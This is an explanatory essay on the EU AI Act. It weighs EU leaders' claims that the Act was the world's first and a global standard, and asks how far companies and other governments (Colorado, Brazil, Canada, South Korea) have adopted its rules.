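# The EU AI Act as a "global gold standard": what Brussels claimed from 2021 to 2024, and what critics answered

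## What EU leaders claimed for the AI Act, and whether it was the first

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sorts AI systems by how they are used and sets stricter rules for riskier uses. It bans a few practices, such as subliminal manipulation and social scoring (ranking people by their behaviour, so that someone who pays rent late might be refused a loan). Firms may sell high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants or assessing mortgage applications, only if they meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Chatbots and deepfakes carry a lighter duty to inform people that they are dealing with a machine or its output. All other systems, including spam filters, face almost no obligations. The high-risk rules cover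 5 to 15% of AI systems, according to a Commission estimate cited in legal scholar Marco Almada's *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective* (2025). Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Their providers must have a copyright policy and share information with regulators and with firms that build on the model. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents.

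The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law on 21 April 2021. The Council, where the national governments sit, and the elected European Parliament then had to agree on it. The Council settled its position in December 2022 and Parliament followed on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, as IAPP reported in *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward*. Negotiators for the three institutions reached a deal on the text in December 2023, in closed talks called a "trilogue". Parliament approved the result on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its provisions did not apply yet. According to Eunews (2024), the bans would apply after six months, the rules for general-purpose models after twelve, and some of the high-risk obligations after 36. In November 2025 the Commission proposed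 delaying parts of this timetable further, in a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

Claims about the Act's influence abroad draw on the "Brussels effect", the law professor Anu Bradford's term for the EU's power to set rules for the world through the pull of its market. People use the phrase loosely, and Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, distinguishes four things it can mean. The first is extraterritorial application, in which the Act itself binds firms based abroad. The law firm Jones Day, in *EU Strikes Political Deal on Landmark Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), notes that the Act covers AI providers wherever they are, and foreign users too when the system's output ends up in the EU. The second is the de facto Brussels effect, Bradford's main subject, which occurs when companies voluntarily extend the EU's rules to their business elsewhere. The third is the de jure Brussels effect,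 which occurs when other governments pass laws modelled on the EU's. (Greenleaf also classes extraterritorial application as "de jure", since the law compels it, but here the term covers only copying by other governments.) The fourth is the passage of EU ideas into treaties and technical standards, which other countries may later write into their own law. For example, an American firm that follows the Act when it sells to a German hospital is obeying the law, but if it voluntarily gives its Brazilian customers the same safeguards, that is the de facto effect.

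### What the leaders said, 2021 to 2024

The European Commission began making large claims for the AI Act on 21 April 2021, the day it proposed the law. In its press release, *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), it announced the "first-ever legal framework on AI" and promised that the new rules would "set the highest standard worldwide". Margrethe Vestager, the executive vice-president responsible for digital policy, added that the EU was "spearheading the development of new global norms" and could "pave the way to ethical technology worldwide". She was more restrained with reporters that day. In *Speech by Executive Vice-President Vestager at the press conference*, she spoke of "our first ever legal framework", which claims a first for the Commission rather than for the world. She spent most of her time on the risk tiers and on what Europe stood to gain. Europe had missed the lead in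 the last wave of digitalisation, she said, but could take it in the next.

Later in 2021 Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, argued for moving quickly. He called the EU the main "pacemaker" in AI regulation and told people not to underestimate "the advantage of the EU being the first mover", Bertuzzi and Noyan reported for the news site Euractiv. They also quoted Roberto Viola, the Commission's top civil servant for digital matters, who was sure that the Act "will become a global standard". Viola thought it had to, because much of the regulation would not function properly otherwise. That amounts to admitting that the law's success at home depends on what happens abroad.

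Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, was the more careful of the European Parliament's two rapporteurs for the bill, the members who steer a law through the chamber. In a 2021 interview for TU Delft's *EU sets the standard for “human-centred” AI*, he said the new law would "certainly influence how other countries set parameters", but he did not predict a worldwide standard like the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. He wanted to move early so that the EU and the United States could keep Chinese views on the use of AI from becoming the international norm.

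He was one of the Act's two main parliamentary authors, and he went further in Washington in the second half of 2022, in a conversation that the think tank CSIS published as *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. He said the Act would be the first "horizontal" AI legislation in the world, meaning one law across all sectors. But he was wary of the habit of "bestowing models upon the world", and said, "We have to look at the Brussels effect differently." He wanted the EU to write its definition of AI close to the one that partners already used at the OECD, the club of mostly rich democracies. He thought Europe and America could agree on values and technical standards, while the legislation in between would stay different because the two sides write law differently. If he was right, nobody should have expected an American AI Act on the European pattern.

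EU leaders were less cautious after the vote of 14 June 2023. Tudorache said that day that the Act "will set the tone worldwide" (European Parliament, *MEPs ready to negotiate first-ever rules for safe and transparent AI*). Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, told reporters that it would "no doubt be setting the global standard for years to come" (IR Impact, *EU parliament approves first landmark AI regulation*, 2023).

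Commission President Ursula von der Leyen made the boldest claim of the period on 13 September 2023, when she told Parliament in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* that "Our AI Act is already a blueprint for the whole world." The Act was still being negotiated in trilogue, and in her next sentence she urged Parliament to adopt the rules as soon as possible. She also called for working with partners to build a new global framework, an expert panel on AI like the one on climate change, and "minimum global standards". In *EU leadership in trustworthy AI*, a blog post that followed the speech, Breton more modestly called the Act "an inspiration for global rules".

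Von der Leyen's later statements were milder too. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England on 2 November, she said that "we need to establish" safety standards "accepted worldwide", according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Ursula von der Leyen highlights issue of responsibility*. After the December deal, in the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*, she welcomed the "first-ever comprehensive legal framework" on AI worldwide and predicted "a substantial contribution to the development of global rules", a weaker claim than a blueprint.

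The other rapporteur, the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei, also used the word "blueprint" at the Reuters NEXT conference in New York on 8 November 2023, as Reuters first reported in *EU AI Act to serve as blueprint for global rules, Benifei says* (2023). He expected other countries to adopt the risk framework "in a different format, less mandatory than the EU one", a qualification that headlines left out. Reuters also reported him telling the audience that the EU's approach matched the voluntary commitments other countries were making, except that "we put it in a law". A foreign version that was not compulsory would therefore lack the feature he thought distinctive.

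Benifei again claimed that the EU was first in February 2024, when the responsible committees backed the deal. He told them that nobody else had yet adopted "such a comprehensive piece of legislation" on AI, Eunews reported. On 13 March the full Parliament approved the text by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Breton wrote on X: "Europe is NOW a global standard-setter in AI." The liberal group wrote that the Act "sets the global norms", and the Socialists and Democrats claimed credit for "the world's first-ever regulation" of AI. Brussels Signal's *‘Digital enforcer’ Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act* (2024) collected these posts along with criticism, including the Left group's complaint that "in a rush to have the first-ever AI regulation" the EU had put Big Tech's interests above citizens' safety. Speaking to Rodriguez Martinez and Carnevali for *Meet the Europeans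 behind the world’s first AI regulation* (2024), Tudorache focused more on how the law would age, explaining that lawmakers had deliberately left the list of high-risk uses open so that new ones could be added.

The Council of the EU announced its final approval of the Act on 21 May 2024 in *AI Act* (2024), calling the law "the first of its kind in the world" and adding that it "can set a global standard". In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025), the political scientist Ben Crum finds this self-congratulatory and argues that EU policymakers had knowingly adopted the logic of the Brussels effect to present their policies. His description of the tone seems fair, but by saying "can" the Council claimed very little, and less than von der Leyen had eight months earlier when she said "already".

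### Breton's announcement of 8 December 2023

*The European AI Act is here!* (Breton, 2023), Breton's statement on the night of the deal, makes more of these claims than any other text of the period. It opens with "Historic!" and declares the EU "the first continent to set clear rules for the use of AI". Breton said the final trilogue had taken 37 hours and offered this as proof of a vibrant democracy. *European regulators agree to landmark regulation of AI tools like ChatGPT* (Deutsch, 2023), a Bloomberg report, put the length at more than 33 hours. Breton also described the Act as "much more than a rulebook" and as a "launchpad" for European start-ups and researchers. He called Europe a pioneer that understood the importance of its role as "global standard-setter".

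Breton also listed the objections he had met since 2019: that regulation was too complicated and too slow, that it would hurt innovation, and that developers should regulate themselves. He attributed them to a "number of companies, backed by non-EU countries", and described their motive: "They knew that the first to establish rules has a first-mover advantage". On his account, the opponents wanted to stop Europe from setting the world's standard and did not really believe their own arguments.

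Breton named no company or country and offered no evidence of what anyone knew. A firm that only wanted to avoid compliance costs would have lobbied in the same way, so the lobbying is not evidence for one motive over the other. Some of the toughest resistance in the last weeks also came from inside the EU. Deutsch reports that France and Germany opposed rules they thought would handicap local companies, at a time when governments were anxious to protect start-ups such as France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Neither government had any reason to deprive the EU of a first-mover advantage. In the passage, Breton assumed, as he had in 2021, that whoever legislates first gets to set the standard, but a sceptic would ask him to prove that.

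His post on X that night was shorter and made a broader claim. The official statement said that start-ups would "lead the global race for trustworthy AI". In the post, which Silicon Republic (2023) reproduced, they would "lead the global AI race". A small European firm could lead in trustworthy AI by behaving better than its rivals, but to lead in AI it would have to beat OpenAI and Google. The post also changed "first continent" to "very first continent", and it left out the accusation, along with any mention of a global standard.

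### Who said "gold standard"

None of the leaders' statements above contains the words "gold standard", although writers on the Act often use them to describe the EU's ambitions. Almada writes that the EU designed the Act "with the explicit aim of establishing a global gold standard", citing a 2021 Commission document. Bertuzzi and Noyan used the phrase in 2021 to sum up Viola's view, but the words they put in quotation marks are "global standard". In Canada, the Conservative MP Michael Cooper told a committee witness that some people had characterised the Act as "essentially the gold standard" and asked whether the witness disagreed. The expression may have come from privacy law. Charles Mok (2025), in *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence?*, applies "de facto gold standard" to the GDPR. The observers' label is a reasonable gloss on "highest standard worldwide", but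 it blends two ideas that the leaders mostly kept apart: that others would follow the Act and that it was the best on offer.

EU leaders made five separate claims about the Act. One was that it came first. Another was that it was the strictest, which is the natural reading of "highest standard", but they soon made this claim less often. By March 2024 Breton was boasting of "regulating as little as possible – but as much as needed".

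A third claim was that companies would not leave Europe because of the Act. In June 2023, Breton said in an interview with Mc Mahon and Liboreiro (2023), *'No one will leave' the EU market because of new AI rules*, that no one could afford to abandon so large a market. He was answering a recent suggestion by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that the firm might leave if it could not comply, which Altman had since withdrawn. Breton may well have been right, but a company's compliance in Europe does not show how it behaves elsewhere. It is at most evidence of extraterritorial application, and the de facto effect requires Bradford's further conditions.

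The talk of blueprints concerns governments, and so the de jure effect, while the "launchpad" concerns Europe's own economy. In *Artificial intelligence*, a statement of 18 June, Breton (2023) argued that regulation would help because it provides "the legal certainty start-ups need to innovate". One of these claims can be true without the others, since a law may be first without being imitated, or widely imitated without helping its home economy.

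### Was it the first?

China had binding rules on AI in force well before the EU had a deal. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued three sets of rules with other ministries. The first, on the algorithms that rank and select what people see in an app, took effect on 1 March 2022. It requires providers to let users switch off personalised recommendations and to register with the state any algorithm that could sway public opinion. Rules on "deep synthesis" took effect on 10 January 2023 and require labels on generated images, sound and video that might mislead people. Interim measures on generative AI services offered to the public in China took effect on 15 August 2023. They require lawfully sourced training data and output that respects "core socialist values".

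This record shows that the Act was not "the world's first-ever regulation" of AI, as the Socialists and Democrats called it, and that the EU was not "the first political entity to agree on a set of rules", as Silicon Republic paraphrased the news. Some journalists qualified the claim. Deutsch wrote of the "first firm guardrails on AI outside of Asia", and The Christian Science Monitor, in *Europe’s first AI rules*, wrote of the "Western world's first" legislation.

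The EU's claim to be first holds, at least against China, if it is limited to "comprehensive" AI law. The three Chinese instruments are administrative rules that each deal with one family of technology, while the Act is a statute that covers hiring, credit, policing, education and medical devices in a single scheme. The law firm White & Case used the most exact wording in *Dawn of the EU's AI Act*, "first comprehensive horizontal AI regulation", which matches what Tudorache had said in Washington. But "comprehensive" refers to the range of sectors and can easily suggest wider coverage than the Act provides. Tudorache himself estimated that 80 to 90 percent of AI would not be regulated at all. The Act was also not the EU's first attempt to govern automated decisions, since the GDPR already had an article on them. Almada, who calls the Act "one of the first", recalls that one commentator in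 2018 described the GDPR as "the first piece of legislation for AI".

The EU is not a continent, since Britain, Switzerland and other European countries lie outside it. China is a country, and few other legislatures cover anything like a whole continent (Australia's does), so Breton's claim that the EU was the "first continent" had hardly any competitors. The lack of competitors made the claim hard to refute, but also meant that it carried little information.

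His claim later in the same statement that the EU was the first to establish "a binding but balanced framework for large AI models" is easier to dispute. China's generative AI measures had by then been binding for almost four months. A defender of the claim could reply that those measures regulate services, not the underlying models, or that they are not balanced, because of the political demands they place on chatbots. The point about services has some force, but the point about balance makes "first" depend on whether one approves of China's rules.

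The EU can also say in its defence that the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before any of the three Chinese instruments. But the proposal was not binding, and the Act's first bans applied only in February 2025, nearly three years after China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect. When von der Leyen spoke of a blueprint in September 2023, a foreign government looking for a model could study Chinese rules already in force or a European text still under negotiation.

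## Would companies apply the EU's rules worldwide?

Anu Bradford's theory does not require the EU to legislate first. She set it out in a 2012 article and a 2020 book, both called *The Brussels Effect*, and it rests on what is cheapest for a company that sells in many countries. Such a company must meet EU rules in order to sell in Europe. If those are the strictest rules it faces, a product that meets them will usually be legal elsewhere too, and the company may save money by making only that product. As Crum notes, Bradford has documented this pattern in competition policy, environmental standards, health and safety, data protection and online hate speech. She expects it where five conditions hold:

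- The market is so large that companies would rather obey its rules than give it up.
- The EU has regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise and legal powers to write rules and enforce them.
- The EU uses that capacity to make rules stricter than those elsewhere.
- The rules apply to an "inelastic" target, one that cannot move away. An investor can shift capital out of Europe, but a company that sells to people living in Europe gains nothing by moving its head office.
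- Production is non-divisible, which means that a company cannot cheaply make one version for the EU and another for everyone else.

By 2023 Bradford and other observers were asking whether the AI Act would fit the pattern. Siegmann and Anderljung had already adapted her conditions to the Commission's draft in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They tentatively expected companies outside the EU to adopt parts of it voluntarily (a de facto effect).

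### How AI fits the conditions

Siegmann and Anderljung judged the EU's market for AI products to be large and noted that multinational firms serve much of it. Multinationals matter because a company that sells only in Europe has no foreign customers to whom it could extend the rules.

Companies have mostly stayed in the EU, as Breton predicted. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from the British think tank GovAI, examines 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU, relative to the United States. Meta did so most often, with about 26% of its releases. The paper tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases it found across the EU and the UK to regulation, mainly data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, although the Act's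 rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

The target is also fairly inelastic. Companies cannot escape the Act by relocating, because it also binds foreign companies that serve the EU market. Siegmann and Anderljung add that if compliance made AI products more expensive or worse and Europeans stopped buying them, the market would shrink and companies would be more willing to leave it. They thought demand for some of the affected products was steady enough to prevent this.

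The EU's regulatory capacity is less convincing so far. Siegmann and Anderljung rated it highly, and suggested that customers elsewhere might take EU compliance as a sign of a trustworthy product. But the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, gained the power to request information and access to models only in August 2026. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reported that the office had not pursued any company by the end of that month.

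Some companies seem to have taken advantage of the delay before enforcement. Since August 2025 the Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that some had offered only a paragraph or two. When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group, assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 as missing, according to its report *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. It found only one summary from a Chinese provider, MiniMax. Companies that neglect this duty in Europe are unlikely to take it on voluntarily elsewhere.

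Siegmann and Anderljung point out that EU rules can have an effect abroad only if they are stricter than other countries' rules in at least some respect. They thought the United States was unlikely to pass stricter laws than the EU. They also doubted that China's rules would spread through companies, because companies often already make separate products for the Chinese market. China has a huge market and a government able to enforce strict rules, so on this argument the first three conditions have little effect without non-divisibility.

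### Why non-divisibility matters most

Siegmann and Anderljung describe the choice facing a company that has already built a compliant version for Europe. It can maintain a second, non-compliant version for other markets or sell the compliant one there as well. Suppose a second version would cost €5 million a year to maintain. The company would sell the compliant version everywhere if doing so cost €3 million in extra checks and lost sales, but would keep two versions if it cost €8 million.

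Separate versions are especially expensive when the rules affect an early design decision. The developer must then split the product near the start, which Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking", and run two sets of technology in parallel. They expected a de facto effect to be particularly likely for medical devices, certain legal technology, some software for managing workers and some systems that sort people by biometric traits. They thought it less likely for credit scoring and many government uses, whose markets tend to be regional. They thought the requirements for risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity were among the most likely to be applied outside the EU.

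Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution in Washington, was more sceptical. In *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also from 2022, he examined how companies build and sell particular kinds of AI and concluded that the Brussels effect would be limited.

Engler thought the EU's rules were most likely to spread worldwide for AI inside regulated products such as industrial machinery and medical devices. Foreign manufacturers already put these products through EU safety checks. A different version for each market would need its own production line and tests, so many manufacturers would follow the EU's rules everywhere. But Engler doubted that the EU would write those rules alone. The Act leaves technical detail to European standards bodies, which work closely with their international counterparts, and foreign exporters and governments can press their views there. A Japanese maker of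 robotic arms might therefore follow one standard worldwide that Japanese firms had helped to write.

Engler used LinkedIn as an example of a service that is hard to divide by region. Its algorithms for placing job advertisements and finding candidates learn from users all over the world, who interact across borders. LinkedIn could hardly isolate a European model from the rest, so changes made for the EU would affect the whole platform to some degree. Engler expected Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, to resist any later law elsewhere that conflicted with the Act.

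Engler expected a vendor of CV-screening software to behave differently from LinkedIn, though its hiring systems are also high-risk. The vendor builds many separate models for different jobs, and perhaps for different regions and languages, so it can apply the Act to the models used in the EU and leave the others alone. It might keep performance logs for all of them, since the logging code is easy to reuse. But human oversight and careful data cleaning cost money for every model, and Engler thought many companies would not pay for them outside the EU. LinkedIn and the CV vendor may face the same legal requirements, so his forecasts differ almost entirely because the vendor can divide its product more easily.

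Engler was unsure about software that manages employees. A multinational may use one system for its whole workforce, including staff in Europe. The vendor could make the system compliant for everybody or charge more for use in the EU.

The exception is the chatbot notice, a line telling users that they are talking to a machine. Engler expected most websites to show it to everyone because doing so costs almost nothing, although they could easily show it only to Europeans. He called this a clear instance of the de facto effect, but acknowledged that the effect would be small. He was less sure about phone apps, which companies often issue in separate national versions. Siegmann and Anderljung saw only a "modest chance" that such labels would spread. They thought it could happen because removing a label that users were accustomed to might look dishonest.

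Neither forecast could cover the final rules for general-purpose models, because the Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for them. But Siegmann and Anderljung anticipated that developers of such models might want every product built on them to meet certain EU requirements by default. Because training a large model twice is expensive, this is one of the better candidates for the Brussels effect.

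Companies can still release a single model in some markets and withhold it from others. In the spring of 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe, and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, were available in only eight EU countries, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. Apple also held back its AI features, but because of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. A company that offers a product in America but not in Europe remains in the EU market without applying the EU's rules elsewhere.

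### Cookie banners as a precedent

Engler's example of the de facto effect was the GDPR, which, with the older ePrivacy Directive, led websites around the world to ask for consent before tracking their visitors. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026) reports a test of how far this effect goes. In January 2025, the researchers visited 525 of the world's most popular websites from servers in ten countries and checked screenshots of the sites for cookie banners. Two of the countries, Germany and Spain, are in the EU. The others were Australia, Brazil, Canada, India, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea and the United States.

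Of the 420 sites that loaded properly in all ten countries, 119 (28%) showed a consent or notice banner in every country. Another 97 showed none anywhere, and 68 showed one only in Germany and Spain. About 310 showed a banner in Germany, and only 38% of those showed one in all ten countries.

Other countries in the study also have privacy laws, but South Korea's probably explains little of why global sites show banners there. At least 36% of the global sites displayed a banner when visited from South Korea, compared with only 1.8% of popular Korean sites. The EU's rules are the likelier cause, though Yu and colleagues caution that their method shows only correlation.

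Cookie banners may also protect people less outside Europe. On a sample of 36 sites, Yu and colleagues found that ignoring the banner instead of accepting cookies reduced connections to trackers by 48.5% in Germany but by only 21.1% in the United States, where the law lets sites track people until they object. They see a "moderate Brussels effect", but think EU law acts mainly as a "Brussels shield", protecting people in Europe and few others.

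These results count against the idea that companies will apply every simple rule everywhere. A cookie banner is about as easy to add to a website as a chatbot notice, yet many sites show it only in Europe, probably because advertisers pay less for visitors who do not consent. Visitors can keep using a chatbot after learning that it is a machine, so Engler may still be right that companies will show that notice worldwide. For more expensive duties, such as human oversight of hiring software, the cookie precedent supports his prediction that companies will comply only where they must.

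### How many companies cite the Act

*Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, is the broadest survey of companies' references to the Act. It covers 2,972 companies. The researchers used a language model to search annual reports, governance pages and other public documents, and analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample. Thirteen percent of the companies claimed to follow a formal framework for governing AI. Of these, 53% cited the AI Act and 12% cited the voluntary framework of NIST, the American standards agency. The report concludes that companies that disclose such details appear to treat the Act as the "gold standard".

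The Foundation also published a separate analysis of the same data, which Hajdari, in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, covered for Euronews. It found that 47% of the companies citing the Act had their headquarters outside the EU, and it described this as evidence of a Brussels effect, though one "not yet broad-based". The percentages sound large because each applies to a smaller group than the last. Thirteen percent of 2,972 is about 386 companies. About 205 of those cite the Act, and about 96 of the 205 are based outside the EU. That is 3% of the sample. (One page of the main report gives 28.7% as the share with a framework, but the text beside it, which says that nearly nine in ten have none, fits only the 13%.)

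Only 676 of the companies in the sample are in Europe outside the UK, and some of those are Swiss or Norwegian, so at least 77% of the sample is based outside the EU. If location made no difference, at least 77% of the companies citing the Act would also be based outside the EU, rather than 47%. At least 16% of EU companies cite the Act, compared with at most about 4% of the others, so EU companies are at least about four times as likely to cite it.

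Hajdari writes that nearly half of the companies citing the Act "have no legal obligation" to follow it, but later acknowledges that it can also apply to companies based outside the EU. A foreign headquarters therefore does not show that a company is exempt. American companies make up 35% of the non-EU group, and many are technology and healthcare firms with substantial business in Europe. When these firms cite the Act, they may be acknowledging a law that binds them. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO themselves suggest that companies are more likely to adhere to a framework when the law compels them, which is an argument for legislation rather than for voluntary adoption.

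A company can also cite the Act without complying with it. The survey records what companies publish, and a company can mention a law in its annual report without changing any product. Only 12.4% of the whole sample reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems, though some companies may comply with the Act without announcing it. The survey did not cover whether companies extend the Act's safeguards to customers outside the EU, which a de facto effect would require.

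*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion piece in The Brussels Times on the same data, argues that companies may find it too complex and legally risky to run separate AI governance systems for different markets. That is plausible for committees and internal policies, which a company can share across its offices. But the piece also notes that some American firms responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services.

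### Chatbot policies and the code of practice

Companies that make chatbots rarely mention the Act in their privacy documents. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 supplementary documents, dating up to August 2025, from 11 providers in five countries. Only the French company Mistral named the AI Act, in a supplementary document. The GDPR's influence was much clearer. Five providers, including China's DeepSeek, identified their "data controller", a term from that law.

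This is weak evidence against the AI Act's influence. Tao and colleagues left out the main privacy policies of Google and Meta, which cover far more than AI, and their data end the month the rules for general-purpose models began to apply. They also noticed that some providers were replacing the names of specific laws with phrases such as "applicable laws". Above all, a privacy policy explains what a company does with personal data, while the Act's duties for general-purpose models concern areas such as testing, copyright and technical documentation.

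The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals directly with those duties. Providers can sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the Act. Hajdari names Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI as American companies that have aligned themselves with "elements" of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Anthropic and Mistral also signed, while Meta refused.

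The signatures show that most of the leading Western developers wanted an accepted way to meet their obligations in Europe, but not that they have promised anything to customers elsewhere. Those customers may still get some of the benefits. If a provider tests a model for dangerous abilities and corrects what it finds before release, everyone who uses that model gets the corrected version, although the technical file the provider prepares for the AI Office can stay in Europe.

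## Have other governments copied the law?

In Bradford's theory, companies help spread EU law to other governments. A company that already follows EU rules everywhere has a reason to lobby for similar rules at home, so that its local competitors bear the same costs. Crum adds that where the EU has less leverage over companies, it also sets a less compelling example for legislators. So far companies have shown few signs of voluntarily extending the AI Act's rules beyond the EU, so the theory gives little reason to expect many foreign copies yet. Siegmann and Anderljung, however, did expect governments to copy parts of the Act.

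A foreign law can resemble the AI Act at three levels. It may share the vocabulary, such as "high-risk" or "trustworthy" AI. It may share the structure, which bans a few uses of AI, puts heavy duties on a listed group of others and leaves most AI alone. Or it may impose equivalent duties, backed by penalties large enough to matter to companies. If a country labels hiring software "high-risk" but asks the vendor only to publish a short description of it, a vendor could sell software there that would be illegal in Germany. A "global standard" implies the third level. Benifei expected foreign versions of his "blueprint" to be less mandatory, so he was predicting only the second.

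A close resemblance between two laws does not prove that one government copied the other. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, points out that regulators in many countries draw on the same ideas about managing risk. The EU draws on them too, and took its definition of an AI system from the OECD.

### Colorado

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the state's AI law on 17 May 2024, four days before the Council gave the EU's Act its final approval. According to Almada, American lawyers described the law as influenced by the EU's approach. Like the EU, Colorado regulated "high-risk" systems and gave separate duties to the developers who make them and the "deployers" who use them. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), deployers had to run a risk-management programme, complete impact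 assessments, tell people when a system played a substantial part in an important decision about them, and offer an appeal to a human where feasible. Companies also had to tell consumers when they were dealing with an AI system.

Colorado's and the EU's lists of sensitive uses overlap only in part. As signed, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered decisions about education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. The EU's list also includes education, employment and essential services, but it adds biometrics, critical infrastructure, policing, border control and the courts. Colorado left out most of the uses in which a state exercises force over people. It banned no type of AI, and the only harm it addressed was algorithmic discrimination, while the EU's Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental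 rights in general. Colorado took the Act's vocabulary, the middle tier of its structure and many of that tier's duties.

None of those duties ever applied, because the legislature replaced the law before it took effect. The start date was originally 1 February 2026 and was later moved to 30 June. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that the state Senate passed the new act by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and that Polis signed it on 14 May 2026. In CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), the Senate majority leader, Robert Rodriguez, called the 2024 law "pretty aggressive" and said he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of" his time.

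Colorado's new act covers "automated decision-making technology" instead of high-risk AI. Lawmakers dropped the general duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. They kept a notice to consumers, a right to correct false personal data and a right to human review after an adverse decision. These provisions are closer to the GDPR's older article on automated decisions than to the AI Act. The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation.

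The new duties start on 1 January 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by xAI delays them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). In late October, Colorado's implementing rules were still an interim draft. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted a firmer commitment and asked for at least twelve months to adjust after the final rules (Crenshaw, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, 2026).

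### Brazil

Brazil's bill follows the EU's structure most closely. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk (excessive, high, medium and low) and bans those in the excessive category, as Tersandro Vilela explained for the outlet BSB Capital after the Senate vote. The banned systems include some that predict crimes. The bill would also create a national system of AI regulation and governance, according to Congresso em Foco, a political news site.

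The Brazilian senators' bill would be stricter than the EU's Act in some respects, however. It would ban systems that select and attack targets without human intervention, whereas the Act exempts military systems. Caldero (2026) reports in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* that the bill would also make AI developers pay the holders of rights in creative work. The Act requires only a policy for respecting copyright and a public summary of training data. Almada adds that the bill is meant to strengthen the protection of fundamental rights. Industry pressure has, however, weakened some of its provisions on high-risk systems.

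Brazil's AI bill has made little progress since the Senate approved it on 10 December 2024. It reached the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, on 17 March 2025, according to the official record (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). A special committee then held twelve public hearings between May and September, which the research group Data Privacy Brasil (2025) has analysed. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, delayed the vote until he could reach an agreement with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). By July the vote had been postponed until after the autumn elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill alongside 37 attached proposals, according to the Senate's news service (Senado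 Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

Brazilian legislators have been willing to follow EU models in other areas. The country already has a data protection law inspired by the GDPR. At the start of December 2026, the Chamber passed a digital markets bill that resembles the EU's Digital Markets Act, despite resistance from American technology companies (Jornal de Brasília, *Câmara dos Deputados aprova regulação econômica das big techs*, 2026). Motta celebrated the vote and said that a fast-changing market needs clear rules (Câmara dos Deputados, *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*). Opposition to EU rules and fear of American companies therefore can't fully explain why the AI bill has waited so long in the same chamber.

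### Canada, South Korea and Peru

Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, when the EU's Act was still a proposal. The bill would have put duties on "high-impact" systems, but it left the government to define that category later. It died in January 2025, when the prime minister prorogued Parliament. The bill is therefore evidence that a government took an interest in the EU's draft, but Canada never passed a law to compare with the final Act.

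South Korea's National Assembly adopted an AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Anda Bologa compared it with the EU's Act for CEPA, a think tank that works on relations between Europe and America, and found that the Koreans borrowed the EU's language of risk and transparency but left out its heavy checks before launch. A developer of a "high-impact" system files a risk review with the science ministry and can choose to seek outside certification. Officials mostly act once a system is on the market, when they can demand corrections or impose fines. The law bans no uses outright, and the government combined it with tax breaks and research funds for Korean AI companies.

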